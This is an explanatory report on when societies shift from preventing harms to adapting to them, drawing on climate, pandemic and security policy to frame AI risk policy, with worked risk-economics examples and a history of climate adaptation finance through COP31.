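# When communities switch from prevention to adaptation, and what that means for AI

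## What is the difference between prevention and adaptation?

Prevention means stopping a harmful thing from arising or spreading. Adaptation means reducing the damage it does, on the assumption that it will exist and spread. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions is prevention, and building flood defences is adaptation. Most policies against large harms combine the two, and the balance changes over time. In climate policy, pandemic policy and computer security, people set out to stop a harm, came to doubt that they could, and moved effort towards living with it. Researchers and officials working on AI are now debating whether to do the same.

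### One harm, from cause to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses spear phishing to illustrate a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Spear phishing is fraud by messages written for one particular victim, usually to get a password or access to a company's computers. In the example, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model that can write persuasive personal messages. The model becomes available to many users, including a cybercriminal, who uses it to automate spear phishing against the staff of an arms manufacturer. One message works, and the criminal gets sensitive files, which is the initial harm. The impact comes when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result.

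Somebody can intervene ahead of each step, and the scheme sorts measures by the step they precede.

| Measure | Comes before | In the spear-phishing case | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development intervention | Development | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, or does not build the harmful ability at all | Prevention |
| Diffusion intervention | Diffusion | The developer releases the model in stages, runs it only on servers it controls, and cuts off customers who break its terms | Prevention |
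| Avoidance | Use | Companies make staff names and contact details harder to find; states threaten phishers with punishment | Adaptation |
| Defence | Initial harm | The manufacturer trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspect emails, and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval | Adaptation |
| Remedy | Impact | The manufacturer keeps some false documents among the real ones; governments give staff with know-how less reason to work for the foreign state | Adaptation |

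Avoidance counts as adaptation, even though it stops somebody from doing something as prevention does, because the model already exists and the criminal can already get it. Bernardi and colleagues classify a measure by whether it changes which AI capabilities exist and how they spread, or holds both fixed and changes something else in society. Punishment also belongs under avoidance, although courts impose it after the crime, because its main use is to deter the next criminal. The remedies in the table work because stolen documents are rarely enough to build a weapon. The buyer also needs to know which documents are genuine, and needs people with the unwritten skills.

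The chain applies to accidents as well as crimes. Without anyone meaning harm, institutions might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems look efficient. The initial harm would be that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. A defence is to require a human in the loop, and a remedy is to remove the system from that role. For an election that someone has manipulated with AI-made video or text, the most drastic remedy listed is to hold the vote again, a long-standing remedy that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all used.

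What counts as prevention depends on which harm you are trying to prevent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer companion essay to the paper, uses the example of a financial scam, where better spam filters are the defence and insurance or compensation for victims is the remedy. A bank's security officer would call the spam filter prevention because it keeps the fraudster out, but someone worried about what AI models can do would call it adaptation because it doesn't change the model or its availability. In arguments about AI, prevention usually means preventing a dangerous capability or its spread, and this report uses the two terms in that sense.

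A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as developers build better ones, and abilities that only frontier models had tend to appear later in cheaper models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Its developer cannot recall the copies, and small teams can often remove the safeguards cheaply. Publishing a model's weights therefore largely ends the chance of a diffusion intervention on that model. Nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous AI capability away from those who would misuse it, has to happen mostly before the weights are published.

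### The same words in older fields

Climate policy distinguishes the two most clearly, and calls prevention "mitigation". *Annex I*, the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, defines mitigation as human action to reduce emissions or to enhance the "sinks", such as forests, that take greenhouse gases out of the air. It defines adaptation as adjustment to "actual or expected climate and its effects". It also recognises that adaptation has limits. At a soft limit, ways to avoid an intolerable risk may exist but are not yet available, and at a hard limit there are none.

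Disaster planners and climate planners use "mitigation" differently. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's terminology entry *Mitigation* (2017) defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, for instance by hazard-resistant construction, and notes that climate policy defines the word differently. A disaster planner would call a flood-resistant house mitigation, while a climate planner would call it adaptation. Disaster managers also use a four-phase model that blurs the line between mitigation and prevention. *The Rise of Resilience* (Boin, Comfort and Demchak, 2010) describes the two as sharing the first phase, before preparation, response and recovery.

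In pandemic policy, "mitigation" means almost the opposite of what it means in climate policy. In *Report 9 Impact of NPIs on COVID-19*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) set out two strategies for governments in March 2020. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic, without necessarily stopping it, to lower the peak load on hospitals and protect the people most at risk. Suppression meant reversing the epidemic's growth and holding cases at a low level. Pandemic mitigation is not pure adaptation, since it does reduce infections. But governments that choose it accept that the virus will keep spreading and focus on making the consequences bearable, whereas climate mitigation means cutting the emissions that cause warming.

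Elimination, the most ambitious pandemic goal, means bringing local transmission to zero and keeping it there. A government's measures alone do not show whether it is pursuing elimination. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lockdown can be used as a circuit breaker for a few weeks until transmission reaches zero, or at varying strength for much longer to flatten the curve. There is some disagreement about where the dividing line between strategies falls. Ferguson and colleagues treated suppression and mitigation as fundamentally different. *Pandemic response strategies and threshold phenomena* argues that only elimination is a true threshold, because transmission cannot occur without undetected cases, and that everything short of it lies on a continuum. If that is right, moving from suppression to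 mitigation is only a change of degree, unlike giving up elimination.

In computer security, prevention means keeping intruders out of a system. Adaptation corresponds to "assume breach", which means expecting that some attackers will get in and designing security to limit what they can reach and how long they go unnoticed. An arms manufacturer does this when it lets only a few employees open its sensitive files.

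### Three things a switch can mean

Switching from prevention to adaptation can mean adding adaptation while prevention continues unchanged, moving money and staff from prevention to adaptation, or abandoning prevention. In the phishing case, adding adaptation would mean that companies train their staff while the developer keeps its safeguards in place. Moving resources would mean that a government cuts its budget for testing new models to pay for that training. Abandoning prevention would mean lifting every restriction on what developers build and release, and relying on spam filters and insurers instead.

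Adaptation's share of spending doesn't show whether adaptation was added to prevention or replaced part of it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. Suppose a government once spent 100 million dollars on cutting emissions and nothing on adaptation. If it keeps spending the 100 million on emissions and adds 37 million for adaptation, adaptation's share is 27%. The share is also 27% if the government moves 27 million of the original 100 million to adaptation, which cuts the emissions budget by more than a quarter.

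Many disputes about adaptation confuse adding adaptation with abandoning prevention. Someone points out that model safeguards let some misuse through and that society should prepare for it. A critic answers that some harms are too great to clean up afterwards. Both can be right, because imperfect safeguards are a reason to add adaptation, and the severity of some harms is a reason to keep prevention. People also make the reverse mistake of treating proof that prevention is imperfect as proof that it is pointless. A safeguard that stops half of all attempts may well be worth keeping, depending on how its remaining benefits compare with its burdens.

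Loose wording adds to the confusion. *Recent Chronology of COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a shift of effort to mitigation once containment was no longer viable, which sounds as if containment was abandoned, but then adds that the two were used in combination. Bernardi and colleagues are more careful and call adaptation a "complement" to measures on the models themselves. But budgets and political attention are limited, so a government that sets out to add adaptation can end up moving resources out of prevention without anyone having argued for it.

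### Anticipation and resilience

The best-known argument for moving resources from prevention to adaptation came from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who thought modern societies spent too much on trying to foresee and prevent danger. *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), defines anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. It defines resilience as the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn to bounce back. A ban on selling certain drugs is an example of anticipation, and a biomedical industry that can produce new drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience.

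His main reason for preferring resilience was uncertainty. Far more harms are possible than ever occur, so a society that guards against all of them will put most of its effort into dangers that never arrive. He had made the case earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued there that technology becomes safer as people learn from error. Early models are unreliable, and engineers remove the faults as they gain experience. A rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error prevents this learning. He added that expensive precautions favour large organisations, which tend to respond in a uniform way, so a mistaken response is repeated everywhere at once.

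Resilience depends on general resources that people can turn to problems nobody foresaw. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, lists organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. This is why Aaron Wildavsky put such weight on economic growth. The article quotes a calculation by the writer Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income does about as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace. The comparison is open to challenge, since healthy people also find it easier to earn more, but it shows how much benefit Wildavsky expected from general resources.

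Wildavsky held that anticipation is the better strategy only when people know what will go wrong, when it will happen, how to stop it and how much to do, and then act on what they know. *Risk and Safety* adds that the cure must not make things worse, and calls these demands "often impossibly" large. Wildavsky's 1979 letter describes the choice between anticipation and resilience as one of balance. He thought that leaving everything to resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, so he would guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the rest as they came.

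A severe enough danger can also justify prevention despite uncertainty. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, wrote that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Trial and error works only if the people who made the error survive in good enough shape to learn from it. This large exception is hard to reconcile with the argument from uncertainty, because someone who cannot tell which dangers are real may be equally unable to tell which of the real ones are survivable.

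Boin and colleagues, writing two decades after the book, found that it had earned much praise but inspired little empirical work, so his preference for resilience also went largely untested. That preference is best read as an argument about where the burden of proof should lie when nobody can predict well.

Wildavsky's anticipation and resilience also do not match prevention and adaptation exactly. A sea wall built for the tides that scientists expect in 2080 is adaptation by the IPCC's definition but anticipation by Wildavsky's, because it commits money based on a forecast. Training staff against AI-written phishing before any arrives is also both. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, and they want it to include forecasting particular threats and preparing for them. Wildavsky's reasoning supports a company's spare cash, competent engineers and practice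 in recovering from failures of any sort more than it supports a defence designed for one predicted attack, which can miss the real threat just as a ban can.

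## When does it make sense to give up on prevention?

Wildavsky left the balance between preventing dangers and coping with them to judgement. Some simple arithmetic helps to show what that judgement depends on.

Let L be the loss if nobody acts. Suppose prevention has a probability q of avoiding the whole loss and otherwise avoids none of it, while adaptation is certain to avoid a fraction a of it. On average, prevention saves qL and adaptation saves aL. If the two cost the same and a government can afford only one, adaptation is the better choice when q is less than a.

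### A worked example

A government with enough money can fund both prevention and adaptation. Adaptation then matters only when prevention fails, so the average remaining loss is (1 − q)(1 − a)L. Suppose each programme costs 10, in the same units as the loss. The table adds the money spent to the average remaining loss.

| Case | Do nothing | Prevention alone | Adaptation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
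| L = 100, q = 0.5, a = 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| L = 100, q = 0.05, a = 0.6 | 100 | 105 | 50 | 58 |
| L = 1,000, q = 0.05, a = 0.1 | 1,000 | 960 | 910 | 875 |

If prevention has a 50% chance of working, adaptation alone costs less than prevention alone, but doing both costs even less. Prevention may therefore still be worth paying for as well as adaptation, even when adaptation is better value for money.

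If the chance that prevention works falls to 5% and the loss stays at 100, the government should drop prevention. Adaptation has already reduced the loss to 40, so a 5% chance of avoiding it is worth 2, far less than the 10 that prevention costs. But if the loss is 1,000 and hard to adapt to, so that adaptation only reduces it to 900, a 5% chance of avoiding the rest is worth 45, and prevention is still worth funding even though it fails 95% of the time.

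In general, prevention is worth adding to adaptation when q is greater than the cost of prevention divided by the loss that remains after adaptation. For a loss of 100 with a = 0.6, this threshold is 10/40, or 25%. For a loss of 1,000 with a = 0.1, it is 10/900, or about 1.1%. Prevention is therefore worth funding even with a small chance of success when the loss is large and hard to adapt to. The same test applies to adding adaptation to prevention. If prevention succeeds 95% of the time and the loss is 100, adaptation that removes 60% of the loss saves only 3 on average, so the government should not fund it.

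The example counts only average costs and assumes that q, a and L are known, although these are usually what people disagree about. The disagreement matters most for the largest losses. In the third case, prevention is worth funding if its chance of success is 5% but not if it is 0.5%, and few people can confidently tell such small chances apart.

The formula also assumes independence, meaning that adaptation works equally well whether or not prevention would have succeeded. Suppose instead that both depend on a competent government. In the first case, let adaptation remove the whole loss where prevention would have worked anyway, but only 20% where prevention would have failed. Adaptation still removes 60% of the loss on average, and adaptation alone still costs 50. But doing both now costs 60, because adaptation is weak when prevention fails, which is when people need it. The best choice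 therefore changes from doing both to adaptation alone, even though q and a are unchanged.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew a similar distinction in 1972, in a theory of how individuals deal with risk. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) restates it as a distinction between self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which reduces the size of the loss if it happens. Diet and exercise make illness less likely, while early detection makes it less severe. The theory treats buying a policy from an insurance company separately, as market insurance.

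Two activities are substitutes when doing more of one makes the other less worth doing. Ehrlich and Yin prove that self-protection (prevention) and self-insurance (adaptation) are substitutes for any given amount of market insurance. In the worked example, where the loss is 1,000, a 5% chance of preventing it is worth 45 if adaptation removes 10% of the loss, but only 20 if adaptation removes 60%. A government that spends less on prevention after its defences have improved may therefore be acting sensibly.

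Shared costs can make prevention and adaptation complements rather than substitutes. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants both to keep hackers out and to recover quickly if they get in. Doing both together is cheaper if one upgrade provides information and equipment for both jobs, but if the jobs compete for the same staff and budget, doing more of one makes the other more expensive.

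Chong also shows that the choice between prevention and adaptation can depend on how the planner measures risk, even when both work just as well as before. In his example, a loss of size 1 has a 30% chance of happening. The planner can pay for prevention, which can reduce the chance to as little as 5%, or for adaptation, which can reduce the size to as little as 0.2. One common measure of risk, Value-at-Risk, is the loss that the planner can be confident of not exceeding, at a chosen level such as 90%. At that level, the best plan reduces the chance of loss to exactly 10% and does nothing about its size. At 95%, reducing the chance far enough is too expensive, so the best plan switches entirely to adaptation, leaving the chance at 30% and reducing the size by 7%.

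A planner who looks at the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called Tail Value-at-Risk, will sometimes use both prevention and adaptation. But if this planner looks only at the worst 1% of outcomes, prevention again appears worthless, because the planner can't reduce the chance of loss below 5%, and so the loss happens in all of them. Planning only for the worst case can make prevention look futile even when it would avoid most of the losses.

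Risk aversion also favours adaptation. Suppose a community faces a loss of 100. A 50% chance of preventing it and adaptation that is sure to halve it both leave an average loss of 50, but a cautious person will prefer the certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100. Ehrlich and Yin accordingly find that, for someone averse to risk, the last dollar spent on self-protection (reducing the chance of a loss) has to achieve a larger proportional reduction than the last dollar spent on self-insurance (reducing its size).

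This kind of caution can leave people worse off. In *Take a risk*, Finnoff, Shogren and colleagues (2007) simulated a manager protecting a hypothetical lake in the American Midwest from zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish that clogs the cooling systems of power plants. The manager could pay to keep the mussels out or to kill them after they settled. More risk-averse managers spent less on keeping the mussels out, because the mussels might not have come anyway and the managers could never be sure the money had made a difference. At a discount rate of 3%, strong risk aversion raised the average yearly probability of invasion by 115%, moderate risk aversion by 40%, and weak risk aversion not at all. Several of the model's biological values were arbitrary, but the direction of the result held when Finnoff and colleagues varied the main ones widely.

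Budgets at the time were much smaller than the spending such models supported. *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure* (2002) estimated that society could benefit from spending up to $324,000 a year to keep zebra mussels out of one lake with a power plant. In 2001, the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 managing all aquatic invaders in all US lakes.

Governments can also neglect prevention because different officials handle prevention and adaptation. In *National Adversity*, Ihori and McGuire (2008) imagine an island that floods every other year. Dikes six feet tall would reduce this to once in six years. The island also stores food in dry years for the next flood. To have 100 pounds in a flood year, it must save all 100 in the one dry year before if it has no dikes, but with dikes it can save 20 pounds in each of five dry years. Dikes therefore make stockpiling cheaper. But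 if the stockpiles let people live equally well in wet and dry years, the officials who build dikes may see no benefit in having fewer floods. They miss the savings on food because those appear in somebody else's budget. In the model, if stockpiling is available at a fair price and nobody coordinates it with dike building, the island builds no dikes.

Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. Moral hazard normally means taking less care because somebody else will bear the loss, but here the island bears all of it. The result is theoretical and doesn't show whether adaptation weakens support for prevention in practice. Similarly, Kane and Shogren (2000), in *Linking Adaptation and Mitigation in Climate Change Policy*, found that policymakers often neglect how the way people adapt changes what emission cuts cost and achieve.

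### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the same kind of multiplication to the risk of human extinction. In the paper's model, a danger has to get past three layers of defence to cause extinction. Prevention stops it from causing a catastrophe. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Resilience keeps enough people alive after a global catastrophe for humanity to recover.

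The probability of extinction is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. The layers do not need to be independent, because g and e are each conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

If c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%, the risk of extinction is 1%, and halving any one of the three reduces it to 0.5%. But taking ten percentage points off c halves the risk, while taking ten points off g reduces it only to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how many times people could halve each factor with the money available.

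However, halving one factor may cost far more than halving another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, and note that a factor close to 100% is often especially hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global whatever anyone does, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead. In the worked example, prevention that works 5% of the time leaves a factor of 0.95, and halving that would mean raising the chance of success to 52.5%. Adaptation that removes 60% of the loss leaves a factor of 0.4, and halving that would mean removing 80%. We can't tell which improvement is better value without knowing what each costs.

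The advice to fund all three layers depends on diminishing returns. Once people have taken the cheap and effective measures in one layer, the next dollar usually does more good in another. This only applies if the budget is fairly large, since a small budget may run out before it covers the cheap measures in even one layer. The model also leaves out the effects of one layer on another. For instance, travel restrictions in a pandemic could slow both the spread of the disease and research on a treatment.

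The model also counts only extinction, so a catastrophe that kills a billion people adds nothing to p if the survivors recover. People who want to avoid those deaths too have a further reason to stop catastrophes early, and should spend more on prevention and response than they would if they minimised only p.

### How effort changes the odds

In the worked example, q is a fixed number. In practice it depends on how hard people try, and the first efforts may achieve a lot or almost nothing.

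Finnoff and colleagues assumed that a little prevention achieves a lot. In their model, the lake has an 8.3% chance of invasion each year. One unit of prevention removes 90% of that chance, and a second removes 90% of what is left. With returns like these, a modest programme gets most of the benefit, and doing nothing rarely makes sense unless even the first unit is very expensive.

Simpson (2008), in *Preventing Biological Invasions*, studied foreign species that arrive by accident in ships and cargo, a case where the first efforts at prevention achieve little. Simpson assumes that once a species has established itself, later arrivals do no further damage. If each shipment has a probability π of starting an invasion, the probability that at least one of S shipments does so is 1 − (1 − π)^S. With 100 shipments and a 5% chance for each, an invasion is 99.4% likely. Halving the chance per shipment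 to 2.5% only lowers this to 92%, while reducing it to 0.1% lowers it to 9.5%.

A weak programme in this situation costs money and prevents almost nothing. Simpson found that the best policy jumps from almost no prevention to strict prevention as the potential damage grows. In one of his numerical examples, it was best to do essentially nothing when the expected damage was below about 60% of the gains from unrestricted trade. Above a critical level of damage, the best policy was to treat shipments stringently and accept less trade. Weak measures, which he calls "band-aids" and "empty gestures", were never the best choice.

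The result depends on the assumption that one invasion does all the damage. Simpson compares his model with an earlier one by Carol McAusland and Christopher Costello, in which each new introduction does further harm. In their model, restricting trade is still worthwhile when preventive treatment costs too much, whereas in Simpson's it is better to let the invaders come. Fraud resembles the earlier model. Every successful fraud has its own victim, so a filter that stops half of all frauds prevents roughly half the harm. Releasing an open-weight model is closer to Simpson's case, because a single release is permanent, and delaying publication by one developer may achieve little if another publishes an equivalent.

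Simpson openly says that his model supports giving up on some harms. But the model also gives a reason for caution, because if prevention works only above a certain level of effort, the failure of a half-hearted programme is poor evidence that a serious one would fail. A claim that prevention is impossible can even become true if it causes people to stop trying. Even where he would not pay for an aggressive programme, Simpson recommends measures that are nearly free. Pilots flying between Pacific islands already inspect their aircraft before take-off, and having them check the landing gear for brown tree snakes would cost very little.

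### Irreversible losses and the value of time

An average treats a loss of 900 as nine times as bad as a loss of 100. This is reasonable for money, but less so for things that nobody can replace. Compensation can pay for a new warehouse, but it can't bring back a dead relative or an extinct species. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covered goods that a market can properly value, and that irreplaceable goods needed a separate theory.

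Some losses are also too large to recover from. Suppose a society can survive any loss up to 500 and faces a loss of 1,000. Adaptation that removes 10% of the loss leaves 900, which would still destroy the society. A 5% chance of prevention is then its only chance of survival, even though adaptation would reduce the expected loss by more. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience but made an exception for dangers of this kind.

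Irreversibility is also a reason to wait before giving up. A government that continues prevention this year can still abandon it next year, when it may know more about the harm, but if it abandons prevention and the harm spreads permanently, anything it learns later will come too late to prevent that. Simpson cites 1974 work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher for the view that caution is often prudent when damage is uncertain and possibly irreversible. He thinks people can take this too far with invasive species, because the famous invasions are worse than most and restricting trade also has costs.

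Delay can be valuable even if prevention is certain to fail eventually. Suppose adaptation would remove only 10% of a loss of 1,000 today, but 40% after five years of building defences. A programme that holds the harm off for five years and then fails has a q of zero, but it reduces the eventual loss from 900 to 600 and spares people the harm in the meantime. If it costs 10 a year, it saves 300 for a total cost of 50. If nobody builds the defences during those five years, people still lose 900 when the programme fails.

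Time matters most for self-reinforcing harms, such as epidemics. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an early response may be much more effective than a late one, and that slowing the spread helps if some other measure can eventually stop or reverse the damage. They recommend maintaining a permanent capacity to respond, with plans that the disaster cannot make unusable. For example, a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

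The time needed to build defences also affects when prevention should end. Suppose the loss is 100, prevention costs 10 and has a 20% chance of working, and planned defences will remove 60% of the loss. Prevention saves 20 on average before the defences exist, which is more than it costs, but only 8 once they are finished. A government that drops prevention when it announces the defences, before they are built, therefore stops too early.

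### Four questions to ask of any switch

Someone who wants to abandon prevention needs to show that its chance of success is below the threshold even with serious effort. When the loss is great, evidence that prevention will probably fail is not enough. A past failure is informative only if people know how much effort went into it.

Whether it makes sense to give up on prevention depends partly on how much loss would remain after adaptation. Spending on adaptation does not measure this, because money can go into defences that remove little of the harm. It also matters who bears the remaining loss and whether they can recover from it, since a small average loss can mean ruin for a few people or a small chance of ruin for everyone.

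Whether it made sense to give up on prevention depends partly on whether there was time to prepare, because defences help only if they are ready when the harm arrives. If they were not ready, it also matters whether prevention could have delayed the harm and whether anyone would have used the extra time to prepare.

Cheap measures that prevent some of the harm are often worth keeping after a more ambitious goal has become unrealistic, especially if each failure causes additional harm or if slowing the harm gives people time to build defences. There may be little worth keeping if a single failure does all the damage and delay brings no benefit.

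## How did climate policy come to accept adaptation, and at what cost?

Governments named both prevention and adaptation in their first climate treaty, but for about two decades they treated adaptation as an afterthought, partly because many people thought preparing for warming meant surrendering to it. When governments did accept adaptation, they added it to emission cuts and never formally gave up on prevention.

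### The taboo on adaptation

In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. They also agreed to plan for adaptation, and rich countries promised to help the most vulnerable countries pay for it. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most rich countries accepted numerical limits on their own emissions, but none accepted a measurable duty to protect people from floods or drought.

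In the 1980s, adaptation featured in policy discussions as an important option. It became suspect as campaigners for emission cuts began to fear that it would give polluters an excuse. Al Gore, then a US senator, wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything is a kind of laziness.

In February 2007, the policy researchers Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz attacked this attitude in "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation", published in *Nature*. They wrote that advocates of emission cuts viewed adaptation with the distaste that "the religious right reserves for sex education", as a compromise that would only encourage dangerous behaviour. Arizona State University, where Sarewitz worked, summarised the article in *Adaptation to global climate change is an essential response to a warming planet* (2007).

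They gave three reasons for lifting the taboo. First, even if countries moved quickly to clean energy, emissions cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, and past emissions had already made some change unavoidable. Second, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as population growth on coasts. Scientists had known for decades that New Orleans was bound to suffer a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005, whatever part warming played in it. Third, the people most at risk were asking for help. In the Delhi Declaration of 2002, developing countries had called for more attention to adaptation in climate negotiations.

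The four also objected to defining adaptation as the cost of failed prevention. Under that definition, climate policy has to protect people only from the extra damage that emissions cause. But a village that floods every few years needs drainage whether or not anyone can prove that warming made the last flood worse.

Those who feared a loss of urgency answered that every government is tempted to leave emission cuts to others, because the cuts cost money now, while their benefits come mostly later and are spread over the whole world. Accepting adaptation as a respectable alternative makes that temptation stronger, and adaptation cannot keep up indefinitely with warming that does not stop. Sarewitz replied that the future would differ from the present "no matter what", and that refusing to adapt would condemn millions of people to death and disruption.

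The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Pielke and his co-authors were describing what vulnerable people needed, while their critics were predicting how politicians would behave. Researchers have since tested that prediction in experiments on public support for emission cuts. The argument from timing was sound, but it supports adding adaptation, not moving resources out of prevention. If cuts take decades to work, governments have to make them long before the damage is obvious. The four overstated their case when they wrote that without much more adaptation the impacts would keep mounting "regardless of even the most effective cuts". That is roughly right for the next few decades, but over a century emissions largely determine how bad the impacts get.

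### From Cancún to Antalya

In 2010, 18 years after first promising to work on adaptation, governments agreed at the UN climate summit in Cancún that it must have the same priority as emission cuts. Under the Cancún Adaptation Framework, they set up a committee to promote adaptation and a process to help poor countries draw up national adaptation plans.

Article 7 of the Paris Agreement (2015) set a global goal on adaptation, which is to increase people's capacity to adapt, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability. In the same article, governments recognised that deeper emission cuts can reduce the need for adaptation, and that greater adaptation needs can mean greater costs. The goal has no numerical target like the agreement's temperature limits of 1.5°C and "well below" 2°C, so it is hard to tell whether anyone is meeting it. Delegates were still working on indicators for it in November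 2026.

In Paris, rich countries agreed to aim for a "balance" between money for emission cuts and money for adaptation, but, as Eco-Business reported in *UN report*, they went on to raise more for cutting emissions. In Glasgow in 2021, they promised to double their 2019 adaptation finance to about $40 billion a year by 2025. At COP29 in 2024, they promised at least $300 billion a year by 2035, which MyJoyOnline notes has to cover both emission cuts and adaptation. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), described the tripling as an "aspiration".

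At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, delegates left a proposed target of $120 billion a year for adaptation undecided, as Carbon Brief reported in *COP31* (2026). The summit's main political text, the "Antalya pact", had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours.

In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the failure. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, and report that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation money. Both accounts describe a pact that collapsed because of disagreement over prevention, although many of the poorer countries at the summit cared at least as much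 about finance.

Delegates did adopt narrower decisions on the global adaptation goal and on national adaptation plans. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, they also agreed that the Kyoto-era Adaptation Fund will serve only the Paris Agreement in future, under a 17-member board on which developing countries keep a majority. They did not agree on the work programme for more ambitious emission cuts, so it goes to the next summit.

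### What it has cost to start late and pay little

UNEP compares the need for adaptation with the money available in a yearly *Adaptation Gap Report*. The main figures in the 2026 edition, as Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) gives them, are these:

| | Billion US dollars a year |
|---|---|
| International public adaptation finance for developing countries, 2024 | 28.2–31.7 |
| Glasgow goal for 2025 | 40 |
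| Finance in 2035 if governments triple it | 85–120 |
| Estimated need of developing countries in 2035 | 305 |

The need in 2035 is about ten times what donors provided in 2024, when finance grew by only about a billion dollars. The promised tripling of finance would cover 20% to 29% of the need. Without inflation, it would cover 28% to 39%, so rising prices would cut its value by more than a quarter. UNEP thought countries might still reach the Glasgow goal, because development banks had probably increased their adaptation funding significantly in 2025.

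These figures leave out what developing countries spend on adaptation from their own budgets, and the estimate of need leaves out what private companies and households require, which could double it. Funding between developing countries has also grown, from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024. A forecast of need nine years ahead is bound to be rough, but even halving the estimate would not close the gap.

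Developing countries have to pay for whatever donors do not fund, or suffer the damage. Nepal claimed $20 million in international support after flooding, which Carbon Brief calculated was only 0.7% of the cost. Andersen has said that worsening warming hits the poor hardest. The countries with the least money for flood defences often contributed least to the problem. According to UNEP figures that Tandon and Keating (2025) report in *UNEP*, the least developed countries accounted for only 3% of the rise in emissions between 2023 and 2024, excluding land use.

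The taboo on adaptation probably explains some of the late start, since governments took until 2010 to give adaptation equal standing. But it cannot explain why finance was still only about $30 billion a year 14 years later. Self-interest better explains the shortfall. A German taxpayer benefits from an emission cut in Kenya, because it slows warming everywhere, but gets almost nothing from a Kenyan sea wall. This may also be why adaptation's share of climate finance has stayed low, at 27% in the OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. If donors met the $300 billion goal and $120 billion of it went to adaptation, the share would rise to 40%.

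Countries have found it easier to write adaptation plans than to fund them. According to Carbon Brief's *UN report*, on the 2025 edition of UNEP's assessment, 87% of countries have at least one national adaptation plan or strategy. Few of them track what their measures achieve, according to MyJoyOnline, so nobody knows how much of the expected damage the plans would prevent. In 2026, Andersen judged that the world is not ready even for the current climate.

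### Where adaptation runs out

More money would help most at soft limits, where protection is possible but not yet available to people. In 2022 the IPCC reported that some households in low-lying coastal areas of small islands had already reached such limits. Techniques to protect them exist. The Maldives, for instance, pumped sand onto a reef to build Hulhumalé, an island higher than its natural ones, but few island communities can pay for anything similar.

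They may not have long to find the money. UNEP expects the sea to rise by another five to ten centimetres by 2050, which would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific and make fresh water salty. UNEP wrote in a September 2026 report that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun" (quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*). Once the sea permanently covers an island, the soft limit becomes a hard one, because no amount of funding will let people go on living there as before.

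Warm-water coral reefs are the clearest case of a hard limit to adaptation. When the sea stays too warm, corals expel the algae that feed them, and they die if the heat lasts too long or returns before they recover. Nobody has a way to cool the water over whole reefs. The IPCC reported in 2022 that some reefs had already reached hard limits. In 2018 it had estimated that 1.5°C of warming would reduce coral reefs by a further 70–90%, and 2°C by more than 99%.

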